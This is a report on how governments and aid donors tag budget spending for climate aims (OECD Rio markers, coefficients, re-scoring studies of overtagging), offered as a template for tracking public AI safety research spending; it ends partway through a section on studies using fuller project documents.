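# Cross-cutting expenditure markers as templates for tagging AI safety spending

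## What an expenditure marker is and why AI safety spending would need one

An expenditure marker, or tag, is a label that a government puts on an item of spending to show whether it serves a stated policy aim, whatever budget line it falls under. Governments use markers for aims that span several ministries. Climate change is the best-known case, though markers for poverty and gender equality came earlier. Nepal began tagging its budget for climate in 2012. By the end of 2020, 19 national and regional governments had developed a method for tagging their budgets for climate, according to the World Bank's *Climate Change Budget Tagging* (2021). *Green budget tagging in practice* (Martinaitis, 2026) reports that 15 European Union member states now tag their budgets for environmental aims.

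Expenditure markers could plausibly also be used for AI safety research, meaning work to find, understand or reduce harm from AI systems. Governments fund this research through several kinds of public body, often within larger AI programmes, and no ordinary budget heading covers all of it.

### Budget categories and the second label

Helis and Jacobs (2008), two specialists at the International Monetary Fund, write that a sound budget system classifies spending in at least three ways: by the body that spends it (administrative), by what the money buys, such as wages or equipment (economic), and by field of government, such as health or education (functional). The categories within each classification must not overlap. A teacher's salary therefore appears once in each, and each classification adds up to the whole budget without double counting.

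Under that rule, spending on an aim that several ministries share has no total of its own. Suppose a transport ministry raises a coastal road by a metre because the sea is rising, and an agriculture ministry pays for drought-resistant seed. The budget records the first as transport and the second as agriculture. Both are spending on adaptation to climate change, but neither appears in the environment ministry's budget. When Mexico matched its budget programmes to the United Nations' 17 development goals, the goals for health, education, water and energy fitted existing categories fairly easily. The World Bank notes that poverty, gender equality and climate were much harder to match.

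Finer categories help only partly. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which keeps the main database of foreign aid, lets donors split one activity among as many as ten sector codes, with shares that sum to 100 percent. Some of those codes are environmental, but *Reporting Rio markers and Environmental-related development finance* (2026), the OECD's handbook for the officials who fill in the database, says that sector codes alone cannot track environmental protection, because donors also pursue it through water, energy and farming projects. Splitting works when a project has separable parts, which the raised road does not.

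A marker adds a second label to spending and leaves the existing categories unchanged. Kenya did this by lengthening the code that its accounting system attaches to each expenditure. Two of the new digits identify the subject, such as climate change or HIV. Another shows whether a climate item concerns adaptation, mitigation or both, and the last gives its degree of relevance. An aid project can carry both a climate marker and a gender marker, so adding the totals for different markers can count the same spending twice. To calculate total climate aid, the OECD adds the projects marked for adaptation to those marked for mitigation and subtracts those marked for both.

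Turning labels into money takes one more step. Each item gets a score, each score has a coefficient (a fixed percentage of the item's budget), and the counted spending is

C = Σ bᵢ × cᵢ

where bᵢ is the budget of item i and cᵢ is its coefficient. Take an invented budget of three items: a solar subsidy of 10 million that exists for the sake of the climate, a railway of 50 million for which climate is a stated but secondary aim, and a hospital of 200 million. With coefficients of 100, 40 and 0 percent, the climate total is 10 + 20 + 0 = 30 million, or about 12 percent of the budget. Two thirds of that total comes from the railway, and the 40 percent is a convention. Nobody measured how much of the railway is "for" the climate. A coefficient of 20 percent would cut the total to 20 million.

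Countries count different shares of a programme's budget. For programmes in the most climate-relevant class, Ghana counts 100 percent and Cambodia 80 percent, while Moldova's method, not yet in use when the World Bank reviewed it, would count 70 percent. Colombia and Ireland count the full budget of programmes with climate as a main objective and nothing else, so they would exclude the railway. In the Philippines, if a programme has some other main purpose, agencies count only the components that address climate change. This component method replaces the conventional coefficient with an estimated share. Bangladesh also subtracts what it would have spent without climate change. It treats seed production and storage as wholly relevant to climate, but counts only 60 percent of the spending because it estimates that the other 40 percent would happen anyway.

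The OECD does not build such a formula into its own markers. It calls their data "descriptive rather than quantitative". The scores show how widely donors take an aim into account, and users decide whether and how to convert them into amounts of money.

### Four choices in every system

Whoever designs a marker has to settle what unit to tag, who scores it, when, and by what test.

Aid donors tag projects, while France tags "actions", the subdivisions of its budget programmes. Tagging larger units takes less work but includes more unrelated spending. In Nepal, for example, planners identify the climate-relevant lines within a programme and then label the whole programme "highly relevant" if those lines make up more than 60 percent of its budget, "relevant" if they make up 20 to 60 percent, and "neutral" if they make up less. Budget reports then give the full amount allocated to the programmes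 in each class, so a programme with a quarter of its money in climate work is counted in full as "relevant". Officials can tag a programme's components only if the budget lists them.

The ministry that spends the money usually does the scoring, because its staff know what the programme does. But they may be careless, or have reasons to score their own programmes favourably. Bangladesh and Ghana avoid this by scoring centrally. Martinaitis, drawing on trials in Baden-Württemberg and Lombardy and a review of the Greek system, recommends that line managers score and a central office checks the scores. That is sensible advice, but checking can overburden agencies. When the Philippines asked agencies for more documents to support their tags, the number of agencies that tagged anything fell sharply, because many could not cope with the extra work.

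Of the 19 governments in the World Bank's review, 16 tagged proposed allocations while preparing the budget, when the information might still influence a decision. Cambodia, Colombia and Ethiopia tagged afterwards, for expenditure reviews. Tagging a plan measures intended spending, and few of the governments later reported what they had actually spent.

The hardest of the four choices is the test, such as whether a marker goes by stated purpose or actual effect. The OECD's markers go by purpose, as stated in the project's documents before the money is paid out. The handbook gives the example of a project to help a health system treat diseases carried by water and insects. The adaptation marker applies if the documents present the project as a response to climate change, but not if they don't mention climate. France also considers effect, so an item with no environmental objective can still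 score as favourable, and one that does damage gets −1. The multilateral development banks go by the type of activity, regardless of its purpose or results.

An item from Lombardy's 2024 budget shows how far the purpose and effect tests can diverge. The region pays households to replace dirty heating systems with certified low-emission biomass ones. The scheme's purpose is plainly green, but Martinaitis points out that its effect depends on how much particulate matter the new boilers emit, where the wood comes from, and whether the household previously burned oil, gas or older biomass. An official can apply a purpose test from the paperwork alone, so better paperwork can earn a better score. An effect test needs evidence, much of which arrives after the budget has passed.

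### Markers and spending targets

A marker describes spending, whereas a spending target commits a government to having a given share of its budget count towards an aim. Checking whether the government has kept that commitment requires a marker or something like one. The EU combined a marker with a target when it promised that at least 20 percent of its 2014–2020 budget would support climate action.

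Attaching a target to a marker affects how honestly people score. None of the national systems in the World Bank's review had a target, so ministries had no immediate reason to raise their numbers. The Bank, by contrast, sets an annual target for the climate-relevant share of its own lending and passes it down to individual business units. The review acknowledges that this gives the units a strong incentive to claim as much as they can, and concludes that such a system needs independent checks.

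A marker may change little without a target. In a 2025 European Commission survey cited by Martinaitis, 60 percent of practitioners reported no clear effect of green budgeting on policy or on the allocation of money. The World Bank also found tagging's effect on allocations hard to determine. There is better evidence that tagging lets people see where the money goes.

AI safety has a proposed spending target but no marker for tracking progress towards it. In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called for at least a third of AI research and development funding to go to safety and ethical use. Insurance Journal (2023) reported that the call applied to governments as well as companies. A finance ministry that wanted to know whether it already met the target would have no record to check. It would also have trouble defining what counts as safety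 spending. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) discusses the same difficulty for computing power: chips are fairly easy to detect and count, but safety research is harder to distinguish from capability research (work to make AI systems able to do more), and legitimate safety research can itself advance capability.

### Where public money for AI safety sits

Public spending on AI safety is awkward to count even in Britain, which has a dedicated body. The AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, does its own research and gives grants. *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects* (Cummings, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the institute announced the first awards of its largest grant programme, the Alignment Project, for work in eight countries. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million, roughly a fifth of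 the total, and Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Anthropic also contributed. Other backers, according to the grants website Granted AI, include the Canadian and Australian safety institutes and UK Research and Innovation, the umbrella body of the British research councils. The £27 million is therefore not all British public spending. If the research councils tagged their contribution and the institute tagged the whole fund, that contribution would be counted twice.

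In the United States, the money is more dispersed. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards body, houses the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. Granted AI reports that the center got $10 million for fiscal year 2026, and that another $45 million went to AI research at NIST that includes red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) and model evaluation. The $45 million total doesn't show how much went to safety work, because it may also cover other research.

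University research is funded mostly through other bodies, above all the National Science Foundation. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* sorted the foundation's AI funding by topic and found that about 6 percent a year went to robustness, about 2 percent each to interpretability and fairness, and about 5 percent, after a steep rise, to privacy-preserving methods. Safety's share of the same grants is therefore about 8 percent if the definition covers only robustness and interpretability, and about 15 percent if it also includes fairness and privacy.

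Defence spending is even harder to track. The Federation of American Scientists points to AI security expertise at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, the Pentagon's research funder, but *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, leaves defence out of its federal total of roughly $3.3 billion for AI research and development in fiscal year 2025. Some budget lines also combine aims that readers can't separate. The US budget proposal for 2025, as summarised in IAPS's *AI Highlights from the Biden Administrations FY2025 Budget Proposal*, had a single $455 million item for AI, cybersecurity and the resilience of the energy sector.

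Analysts who want a figure for national AI safety spending tend to use the budgets of the safety institutes. The Center for AI Policy's *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers* compares countries this way, and the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* puts the American center's budget at roughly a tenth of its British counterpart's. These comparisons are fair for institutes, but like any administrative total, they omit spending elsewhere, such as a robustness grant from the National Science Foundation or a British research council's grant outside the institute's programmes. The true gap in national effort could therefore be larger or smaller. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which assesses 24 countries, avoids the problem by defining readiness through laws, institutions, standards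 and similar arrangements rather than spending.

Even the total spent on all AI research is uncertain. SCSP (2024), an American policy group, said that federal AI research money is hard to track because reporting is not standardised or timely. *One Bad NOFO?* (2025) examined the notices in which US agencies invite grant applications and found grants discussing AI that the official spending records had missed.

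### Other ways to count, and proposals so far

A marker is not always the right remedy. The OECD's *Green Budget Tagging* advises governments to ask first what problem they want to solve and whether another tool would work. It predicts that tagging would add little in Switzerland, where officials must already analyse the environmental effects of new policies.

The obvious alternative to a marker for AI safety spending is a keyword search, which requires no extra work from grant officers. The OECD's *A new approach to measuring government investment in AI-related R&D* used this method for AI as a whole, searching project abstracts from 13 funding agencies and programmes. It counted a project as AI-related if the abstract contained one unambiguous term, such as "machine learning", or two ambiguous ones, such as "neural network". The funding it identified rose from $207 million in 2001 to almost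 $3.6 billion in 2019, though part of the rise reflects gaps in the early data. It then grouped the projects by subject under five broad themes, none of which was safety.

Repeating the exercise with safety terms would be a low-effort start, but it would probably work less well than the original. "Safety" and "robustness" are common words in medicine and engineering, and an abstract seldom shows whether safety was the reason for a grant or just one work package in five. The officer who approved the grant is better placed to know this and would record it when applying a marker.

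The OECD's 2026 aid markers cover the environment, democratic governance, disaster risk, gender equality, maternal and child health, nutrition and disability. None covers AI, and no government or researcher appears to have published a proposal for a marker of AI safety spending.

The nearest thing to a marker for AI safety spending is a proposed tax credit. Axios (2025) reported that in March 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation began lobbying Congress for a 25 percent credit on company investment in AI security research and responsible development. The credit would apply to private money, so it would not track public budgets, but the group still had to write a rule for which investments count. The proposal lists qualifying research areas, including human–AI collaboration. It would reward only companies that spend more on those areas than they did the year before,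 and it would require them to publish their findings, partly so that outsiders can judge whether the research was worth the credit.

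## The OECD's Rio markers and how scores become money

The Rio markers are labels that aid donors use to show whether a project serves any of four aims: protecting biodiversity, limiting climate change (mitigation), coping with it (adaptation) or combating desertification. The name comes from the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, which gave rise to the UN conventions on climate change, biodiversity and desertification. Richer countries promised under those conventions to help poorer ones carry them out, and the OECD designed the markers to help donors report that support.

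In 1997 the OECD's working party on aid statistics approved four general policy markers, one of them for aid to the environment. The OECD then added markers for the three Rio conventions, at first through separate surveys that began around 2000. It moved them into its regular aid database for a trial in 2004 and made them permanent in 2008. The original climate marker mostly covered mitigation, so in 2009 the OECD renamed it and added a marker for adaptation, which donors first applied to 2010 spending. Climate aid figures for earlier years therefore mostly cover mitigation.

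The 32 members of the Development Assistance Committee, the OECD's group of donors, must apply the markers to their official aid. A few kinds of aid are exempt, including general budget support, administrative costs and the cost of hosting refugees in the donor country. Donors also leave their core contributions to multilateral institutions unmarked, because those institutions report their own spending.

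### How an official scores a project

An official who has not examined a project for a given aim should leave the field empty. A score of 0 means that someone examined the project and found that it does not significantly target the aim. Suppose a donor gives $100 million, of which $20 million goes to projects marked for biodiversity, $30 million to projects scored 0, and $50 million to projects that nobody examined. The marked projects make up 20 percent of all its aid but 40 percent of the aid it examined.

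The OECD's *Stock Take Report on Members' Reporting Practices on Biodiversity-related Development Finance* (2024) drew on a survey of all 32 members and on the aid database. Fifteen members had screened all their aid commitments for biodiversity in 2021–22, but Poland had screened 47 percent and Estonia 15 percent. Some scores were missing only because officials had screened a project and then failed to enter the 0.

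For a project that someone does screen, the binding rules are in the OECD's *Draft updated Converged Statistical Reporting Directives for the Creditor Reporting System (CRS)* (2026), which the committee approved in May 2026. They set out three questions in order:

1. What objectives do the project documents state?
2. Do any of those objectives meet the marker's criteria?
3. Would the donor have undertaken the activity, or designed it that way, without that objective?

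An activity scores 0 if none of its stated objectives meets the criteria. It scores 1, for a significant objective, if one does but the donor would have gone ahead without that objective. It scores 2, for a principal objective, if the donor would not have gone ahead without it.

Marker scores depend on the documents the donor used to make its funding decision. For example, a donor that contributes to a pooled forestry fund because forests shelter rare species can use the biodiversity marker if its own documents give that reason. According to the OECD's May 2026 handbook, citing a national development strategy that has some biodiversity element is not enough.

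The third question is hard to apply because the OECD's directives and the handbook treat the words "or designed that way" differently. The directives include them in the test for a principal objective. The handbook omits them from that test and lists a similar feature, that the donor would have designed the activity differently without the aim, as a sign of a significant objective. Suppose a donor would have paid for a power station anyway but chose renewable energy for the sake of the climate. The directives give this kind of redesign as an example of a principal objective, but an official who asked only whether the donor would have funded a power station would choose significant. Either score seems defensible. If the donor counts significant projects at 40 percent, the choice determines whether the other 60 percent of the project's budget counts toward the climate total.

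The directives also give an automatic principal score to a project that comes out of a national action plan under one of the conventions, on the reasoning that the convention motivated the project. This saves work but skips the third question, since a government can include in its adaptation plan an irrigation scheme that donors would have funded anyway. The handbook is more cautious and treats support for such a plan as one sign among several that a principal score is likely.

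### What does not qualify

The OECD tells officials to be wary of four kinds of claim. One is that the project avoids harm, for instance by applying environmental safeguards or repairing damage it causes itself. Another is that it obeys local environmental law. Ordinary good practice, such as efficient lighting or a new building that suits the local climate, doesn't qualify either. Neither do token measures and vague declarations of intent, so a school renovation that adds some greenery to the roof should normally get a 0. Almost any competently run project could make one of these claims, so if officials accepted them, the marker could no longer be used to distinguish between projects.

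The OECD's guidance also advises against marking the most carbon-intensive activities, such as fossil fuel power generation, as mitigation, even when a project would reduce their emissions.

Officials should look for specific activities that serve the aim, and preferably for indicators that track the results, although the OECD does not strictly require indicators. For a principal score, the title and description should make the aim unmistakable. The OECD checks these texts both manually and automatically, sometimes with AI models, and sends a project back to the donor if the link to the environment is unclear.

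The score still depends heavily on who assigns it. In the OECD's biodiversity survey, 19 members said that project officers assign the marker, often without specialist knowledge. Fifteen assign it while designing or registering the project, but ten do so after approval or even completion, although the marker is meant to reflect what the donor intended beforehand. Most members check the scores in some way. Members reported that a principal objective is usually easy to recognise, whereas the significant score is often subjective.

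Donors have already tried a finer scale. For a few years the desertification marker ran from 0 to 3. Several members recalled that this did not improve the results and confused non-specialist staff, and the OECD went back to three values. In the 2024 survey, 17 members wanted to keep the present scale. Two wanted an extra step between 0 and 1, so that a large project with a small biodiversity component would not have to be scored as either 0 or 1 ("significant").

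### The adaptation test and default scores

Adaptation needs a stricter test than the other aims because any sensible project is suited to the place where it happens. A well in a dry region helps people cope with drought whether or not the climate is changing. The OECD therefore requires that the documents state adaptation as an objective and that the project contain specific measures to achieve it. It also recommends three steps, above all for officials who want to justify a principal score:

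1. Set out the climate risk, with evidence.
2. State the intention to address that risk.
3. Show a clear and direct link between the risk and the project's activities.

One of the handbook's examples of adaptation is a donor rebuilding a flood-destroyed road to withstand the changing climate. To pass the first step, the project documents would need evidence about future floods in that district, not just a mention of last year's damage. To pass the second, they would need to state that the project aims to keep the road open during such floods. To pass the third, they might describe larger culverts and a higher embankment, and explain how these deal with the expected water levels. A project that described the risk but rebuilt the road to its old standard would fail the third step.

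The three steps make it harder to add a paragraph about climate change to an otherwise unchanged project. But they are a recommendation, and they don't show how much of the road's cost is due to the climate.

A project's sector code sometimes determines its score. A project whose only sector code is biodiversity gets a principal score on the biodiversity marker by definition, and any code under "general environmental protection" gives a project a principal score on the broader environment marker. These defaults don't apply if the donor divides the project among several codes. For other sectors, the OECD publishes a table of likely scores with examples. An entry of "0 or 1" means that projects in the sector usually don't qualify but sometimes merit a significant score. Donors may depart from the table.

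### Projects with more than one marker

A project can have two principal scores, but the OECD asks for explicit justification, because the donor is claiming that the project would not have gone ahead without both aims.

The OECD's *Increasing transparency between climate and development finance* (2024) includes three entries from the aid database that show how much subtracting overlaps can matter.

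| Project | Amount | Mitigation | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farming and rural development around hill lakes | $6.7 million | 0 | 2 |
| Infrastructure programme in Indonesia | $7.0 million | 1 | 1 |
| Energy sector reform in Tanzania | $19.9 million | 2 | 1 |

All three projects have an adaptation score, so the adaptation total is $33.6 million. Two have a mitigation score, which makes $26.9 million. Adding the totals gives $60.5 million, but the same two projects are in both, so the correct sum is

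climate total = adaptation + mitigation − both = 33.6 + 26.9 − 26.9 = $33.6 million.

Belgium avoids the subtraction by dividing each project's budget among the markers beforehand. According to the OECD's *Results of the survey on the coefficients applied* (2023), a Belgian project with principal scores on all four Rio markers counts as 25 percent for each. The four amounts add up to the project's budget, which prevents accidental double counting. The drawback is that Belgium's biodiversity figure falls whenever officials decide that a biodiversity project also has climate as a principal aim, even though the project hasn't changed.

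### From scores to climate finance

The $33.6 million is the full budget of three projects that relate to climate change. The OECD calls such a figure "climate-related". It reserves "climate-specific" for the part of a project's money that goes exclusively to climate action, which a marker does not record. The OECD therefore calls its marker data descriptive. In its directives, it instructs statisticians to show principal and significant projects separately and to present their sum as an estimate or "upper bound".

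But governments needed climate-specific figures. In 2010 developed countries committed to mobilising $100 billion a year for climate action in developing countries by 2020, a goal later extended to 2025. Under the Paris Agreement they must report climate-specific amounts to the UN's climate convention, but each country may choose its own method. Most countries already had marker scores for every project, and applying a coefficient to those was the easiest way to get an amount.

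The OECD has asked its members several times how they convert marker scores into amounts of money. *Results of the survey on the coefficients applied* (OECD, 2024) reports replies from thirty members about spending in 2021–22. Twenty mainly used fixed coefficients, six started from the markers or combined them with project-level estimates, and four did not base their climate reports on marker data.

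The 20 countries with fixed coefficients nearly agree about principal objectives. Nineteen count the whole project, and Switzerland counts 85 percent. They differ much more over significant objectives:

| Coefficient for a significant objective | Members | Counted from a $10 million project |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Canada, New Zealand | $3 million |
| 40% | EU, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Netherlands, Norway, Portugal, Sweden | $4 million |
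| 50% | Austria, Denmark, Germany, Japan, Spain, Switzerland | $5 million |
| 100% | Czechia, Iceland, Poland, Slovenia | $10 million |

Canada would report $3 million of climate finance for a $10 million irrigation project with a significant score for adaptation and a 0 for mitigation. For the same project, the EU would report $4 million, Germany $5 million and Poland $10 million.

The coefficients also determine which scoring decisions matter. For the EU, raising the irrigation project from 0 to 1 adds $4 million, and raising it from 1 to 2 adds another $6 million. For Poland, the first step adds the full $10 million and the second adds nothing. Poland's climate total therefore depends entirely on the distinction between "not targeted" and "significant", which donors find the most subjective part of the scoring. Several re-scoring studies have found wrong scores, and these errors carry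 over into the total.

Most countries apply the coefficient for the higher of the two climate scores, so a project with two significant scores counts no more than a project with one. Germany, however, counts a project with one significant climate score at 50 percent and, according to the survey, counts a project with both markers at 100 percent, whatever the scores. If German officials decided that the irrigation project also had mitigation as a significant objective, the amount counted would rise from $5 million to $10 million.

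Even donors with the same coefficient can report different amounts for a given year. The EU reports money in the year it commits it, while Ireland reports money in the year it pays it out. If the irrigation project were funded in five equal yearly payments, the EU would report $4 million in the first year and nothing afterwards, and Ireland would report $800,000 each year.

### Where the coefficients come from

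The OECD acknowledges that there is no common standard for these shares and that some donors give little evidence for theirs. The earlier survey, on 2019–20 spending, suggests that the choice of share often had little to do with the projects' content. Canada counted projects with a significant objective at 30 percent for climate change, 50 percent for biodiversity and 100 percent for desertification. Germany counted significant biodiversity projects at 50 percent if the environment ministry had commissioned them and at 20 percent if the development ministry had. The OECD suspected that the desertification convention's reporting system partly explained the shares used there, because it pre-fills the full value of all marked projects and several countries may have taken that as the rule.

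Donors have been moving towards 40 or 50 percent. Some told the OECD that they had switched to 40 percent for biodiversity because it reflected their spending more fairly. Others wanted to match the most common figure among donors, or the EU, which also uses 40 percent in its domestic budget. Matching other donors makes the totals easier to compare, but it isn't evidence that 40 percent is right.

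The better evidence comes from countries that estimate a share for each project, and it suggests that 40 percent may be too high. In the OECD's 2024 survey, France's development agency's most common shares for significant projects were 22 percent for adaptation and 23 percent for mitigation. Finland's were 20 and 10 percent, and Belgium's usual shares were between 10 and 30 percent. The Netherlands normally applies 40 percent, but when it estimated the shares individually for a small selection of larger programmes, they ranged from 1 to 27 percent.

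These figures are inconclusive. They are the most common values, which may differ from averages weighted by spending, and the countries fund different kinds of project. The Dutch may have singled out those programmes because 40 percent looked too high. The French figure could never exceed 50 percent because of how France assigns its scores. Still, the estimates don't support counting every significant project in full.

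People outside government can't estimate a project's climate share much more accurately. *The Climate Finance Files Methodology*, by the ONE Campaign, an advocacy group that publishes its own climate finance data, also counts significant projects at 40 percent. The group points out that only the donors could work out how much of each project goes to climate change, and that most don't.

### Estimating a share for each project

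The multilateral development banks do make such estimates, using the component method. The World Bank committed $61.2 million to a transport project in the Indian state of Meghalaya. In the OECD's data, 2 percent of that sum counts as mitigation and 6 percent as adaptation, a total of $4.9 million. A donor country that funded the same project, gave it a significant score and applied a coefficient of 40 percent would have reported $24.5 million in climate finance.

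The method can also divide a project between aims. The Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries, committed $8.4 million to solar microgrids in Haiti and assigned 60 percent to mitigation and 40 percent to adaptation. Because the two shares add up to 100 percent, the whole commitment counts as climate finance, with no overlap to subtract.

Britain, the main example among donor countries, told the UN in its *UK Biennial Finance Communication 2020* that it assesses wider development programmes one by one to decide which components count as climate finance. The markers help officials judge whether a programme is eligible, but they don't determine how much of it counts. According to the OECD, in 2019–20 Britain counted between 5 and 100 percent of the funding for projects scored "significant" for climate, and its climate report included only about a fifth of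 all activities with a Rio marker.

Estimates of British climate finance based on the markers could therefore be badly wrong. *Sources of information on UK climate finance*, by the aid data analysts Development Initiatives, found that British aid with Rio markers fell by 89 percent between 2019 and 2021. The group considered this implausible, because spending on the projects in the government's official climate report had fallen by only 52 percent. Officials perhaps have less reason to keep the score accurate when it has no effect on the published total.

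France's development agency, which handles most of the country's climate-related projects, estimates what share of a project is climate finance and then derives the marker from that share, the reverse of other donors' approach. A project is scored as significant if the share is at least 5 percent but below 50 percent, and as principal if it is 50 percent or more. France reports the estimated share itself, so the score doesn't affect the reported amount. Other French agencies still use fixed coefficients of 100 and 40 percent.

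This gives France more informative amounts, but its scores no longer match the OECD's definitions. Suppose 60 percent of a water project's budget pays for flood protection to adapt to climate change, and France would have funded the project anyway to supply water. The agency's rule makes climate a principal objective, but under the OECD's rules it would be only a significant one, because the donor would have gone ahead without it. Adding up French and German "principal" projects therefore mixes scores based on budget share with scores based on motive.

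Component estimates take more work than a coefficient, and they depend just as much on rules about what to include. Britain changed those rules in 2023, partway through a pledge to spend £11.6 billion on climate finance over the five years to 2025–26. *UK aid's international climate finance commitments*, a review by the country's aid watchdog, ICAI, found that keeping the pledge had come to depend on these changes. The largest change it describes was to count a share of Britain's core contributions to the development banks, which added £746 million. Three years earlier, the government had cited the exclusion of those contributions as proof that its accounting was robust.

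ICAI's *International Climate Finance*, part of the same review, attributed up to a further £266 million to new rules for the state-owned investor British International Investment. It also found that officials had searched existing aid programmes for anything eligible and identified another £215 million. If all three items fall within the pledge period, they come to about £1.2 billion, or a tenth of the total.

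Some of these changes are reasonable. The development banks do spend money on climate action, and the share that ICAI cites for the World Bank, 31 percent in 2021, comes from OECD data on what the banks finance. Another change is harder to defend. Table.Media's *How the UK misrepresents its climate financing* (2024) reported that Britain now counts as climate finance 30 percent of its humanitarian aid to the countries most affected by climate change, even for projects with no direct connection to the climate. This percentage is a fixed coefficient that is not based on a marker score.

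The effect will outlast the original pledge. Carbon Brief's *UK is halving its climate finance for developing countries* estimates that £1.7 billion, or about 28 percent, of British climate finance between 2026–27 and 2028–29 would not have counted under the old rules.

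## Studies that re-scored climate aid projects

Donors score their own projects, and since 2008 several groups of researchers have checked those scores by re-scoring projects in the OECD's aid database. All of them found a lot of overtagging, which means marking a project that doesn't meet the criteria or giving it a higher score than the criteria allow. Their estimates range from about a third to three quarters of the marked projects. Much of that range comes from differences in what information the researchers had and how they treated projects they couldn't judge.

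### The adaptation projects of 2012

Weikmans, Roberts and colleagues (2017), in *Assessing the credibility of how climate adaptation aid projects are categorised*, re-scored all 5,200 projects that donors had marked for adaptation in 2012. The United States applied no Rio markers that year, so its projects are missing. The researchers read each project's title and description in the database and applied the OECD's definitions. They counted a project as adaptation if either text contained a clear adaptation component or an allusion to building resilience.

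| Score | Donors | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | 1,393 | 874 |
| Significant | 3,807 | 443 |
| Not adaptation | – | 3,444 |
| Too little information | – | 439 |

Two thirds of the projects did not explicitly target adaptation. These included a contribution to a World Trade Organization trust fund and the redevelopment of a resort on the Pacific island of Niue. More than 70 percent of the projects scored "significant" had no clear link to adaptation or too little information to judge, compared with somewhat more than a third of those scored "principal".

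Re-scoring cut the donors' adaptation total from $10.1 billion to $2.35 billion, and the part with adaptation as a principal objective from $2.7 billion to $1.2 billion. Applying a coefficient to significant projects would not have removed the error. If every donor had counted them at 40 percent, the claimed total would have been about $5.7 billion and the corrected one about $1.7 billion, still a cut of 70 percent. The ten largest projects alone accounted for $1.8 billion. Weikmans and colleagues judged eight of them overtagged and the other two correctly scored as significant.

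Every donor except Canada overtagged more than half of its projects. Greece and Portugal overtagged all of theirs, though each had marked only six. These national rates are higher than the overall rate because they count projects with too little information as overtagged.

The study has important weaknesses. The researchers had the resources for only one round of coding, so they could not measure how often a second reader would have agreed. They also worked from descriptions that are often very short. The OECD requires a project's documents to state the adaptation objective, but the database holds only a summary of those documents, so a description that omits climate change is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove that the donor broke the rule. Weikmans and colleagues concede that officials may have known more about the projects than the researchers did, but add that in some countries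 the person who assigns the score has only the database entry to go on. The researchers also looked only at marked projects, so they could not find adaptation projects that donors had failed to mark. The $2.35 billion is therefore a corrected version of the donors' claim, not an estimate of all adaptation aid in 2012.

The OECD secretariat had already come to a similar view of the significant score in 2013, when it reviewed the descriptions of adaptation projects from 2010 and 2011. Those with a principal score generally showed a focus on adaptation, but those with a significant score "seldom made the adaptation objective explicit". The secretariat acknowledged that donors might have had climate change in mind without saying so, but pointed out that the criteria require them to put it in writing. It also found that donors gave different scores to contributions to the same multilateral fund.

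Some donors have checked their own scores, presumably with better access to the project files. A 2011 Swedish review found that only half of the country's adaptation projects were labelled correctly, the lowest share for any of the four Rio markers. Switzerland and Finland found similar levels of overtagging in their own projects.

### Keyword searches

The earlier studies covered many more projects and read most of them less closely. *The Reality of Official Climate Aid* (Roberts, Starr and colleagues, 2008) sorted a random sample of about 115,000 aid projects from 2000 to 2006 by the kinds of activity named in their titles and descriptions. Donors had marked 7,771 of these for climate change. The researchers could confirm only 25 percent of the marked projects as climate projects and judged that 70 percent were not. Their definition was fairly generous, since it included hydropower and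 disaster prevention.

Michaelowa and Michaelowa (2010), in *Coding Error or Statistical Embellishment?*, searched almost 637,000 projects from 1995 to 2008 for climate-related terms and checked the matches by hand. They discarded most of the matches because the terms appeared in unrelated contexts. They also rechecked 8,854 projects that donors had marked but the search had missed. The marked projects included a "love movie festival" and the "monetary climate" of the Democratic Republic of Congo, both from Belgium, and an American study of elephant calls.

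One table in their results shows how much the rate of overtagging depends on definitions. Of the 10,414 projects donors had marked, 3,226 (31 percent) clearly had nothing to do with climate change. Another 2,867 had descriptions too thin to judge, and adding them brings the share to 59 percent. The marker officially covered only mitigation at the time, and by that standard 73 percent of the marked projects did not qualify or could not be confirmed.

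Theirs is also the only one of these studies that counted unmarked climate projects on a large scale. They found 3,254 mitigation projects without a marker, more than the 2,798 that had one. Many of the unmarked projects had probably never been screened, which is a different failing from scoring them wrongly. Even so, a total built on marker data can leave out genuine climate projects as well as include spurious ones.

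In 2010 the OECD's secretariat replied to the Michaelowas. As Weikmans and colleagues summarise it, the reply made four objections:

- Keywords cannot capture the variety of climate projects.
- Public descriptions are sometimes too short to show what a project is for.
- Counting projects gives one worth a few thousand dollars the same weight as one worth $100 million.
- Donors used the marker only voluntarily before they reported their 2006 spending, so earlier data are a poor test.

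The first objection is weaker than it looks because the Michaelowas read the marked projects that their search had missed. The last objection is stronger, especially against Roberts and colleagues, whose sample includes no projects from after 2006.

Junghans and Harmeling (2012), in *Different Tales from Different Countries*, studied the first year of adaptation data, for 2010, for the German environmental group Germanwatch. They looked at money as well as project numbers. They searched 6,107 marked projects for 49 terms, and 55 percent contained at least one. The list was broad, including "water", "food", "capacity" and the fragment "eco", which also occurs in "economic". One project that passed the filter was about Indonesia's "trade and investment climate". After reading the matches by hand, they found a stated adaptation objective in 2,118 projects, or 35 percent of the total. They thought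 about 38 percent of those were scored principal but should have been scored significant, and that 168 had the opposite error.

The ten largest projects, worth $2.9 billion, were all overtagged. This finding is better supported than the rest of the study because the researchers checked project documents for these ten instead of relying on the database. The ten included $416 million from Japan for water supply in Iraq, which was needed because of years of insecurity and rising demand. Across all projects, re-scoring reduced the $8.7 billion that donors had reported to $3.9 billion, and to $2.7 billion once the researchers halved the budgets of projects that should have had the lower score.

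### What fuller documents change

Reviewers with complete project files find less overtagging than those who read only short descriptions, as would be expected if short descriptions hide genuine adaptation work. The aid charity CARE had experts re-score 117 projects using detailed documents. *Estimating Overreporting in the Creditor Reporting System on Climate Adaptation Finance* (Borst, Wencker and Niekler, 2023) used the results to correct the older estimates.

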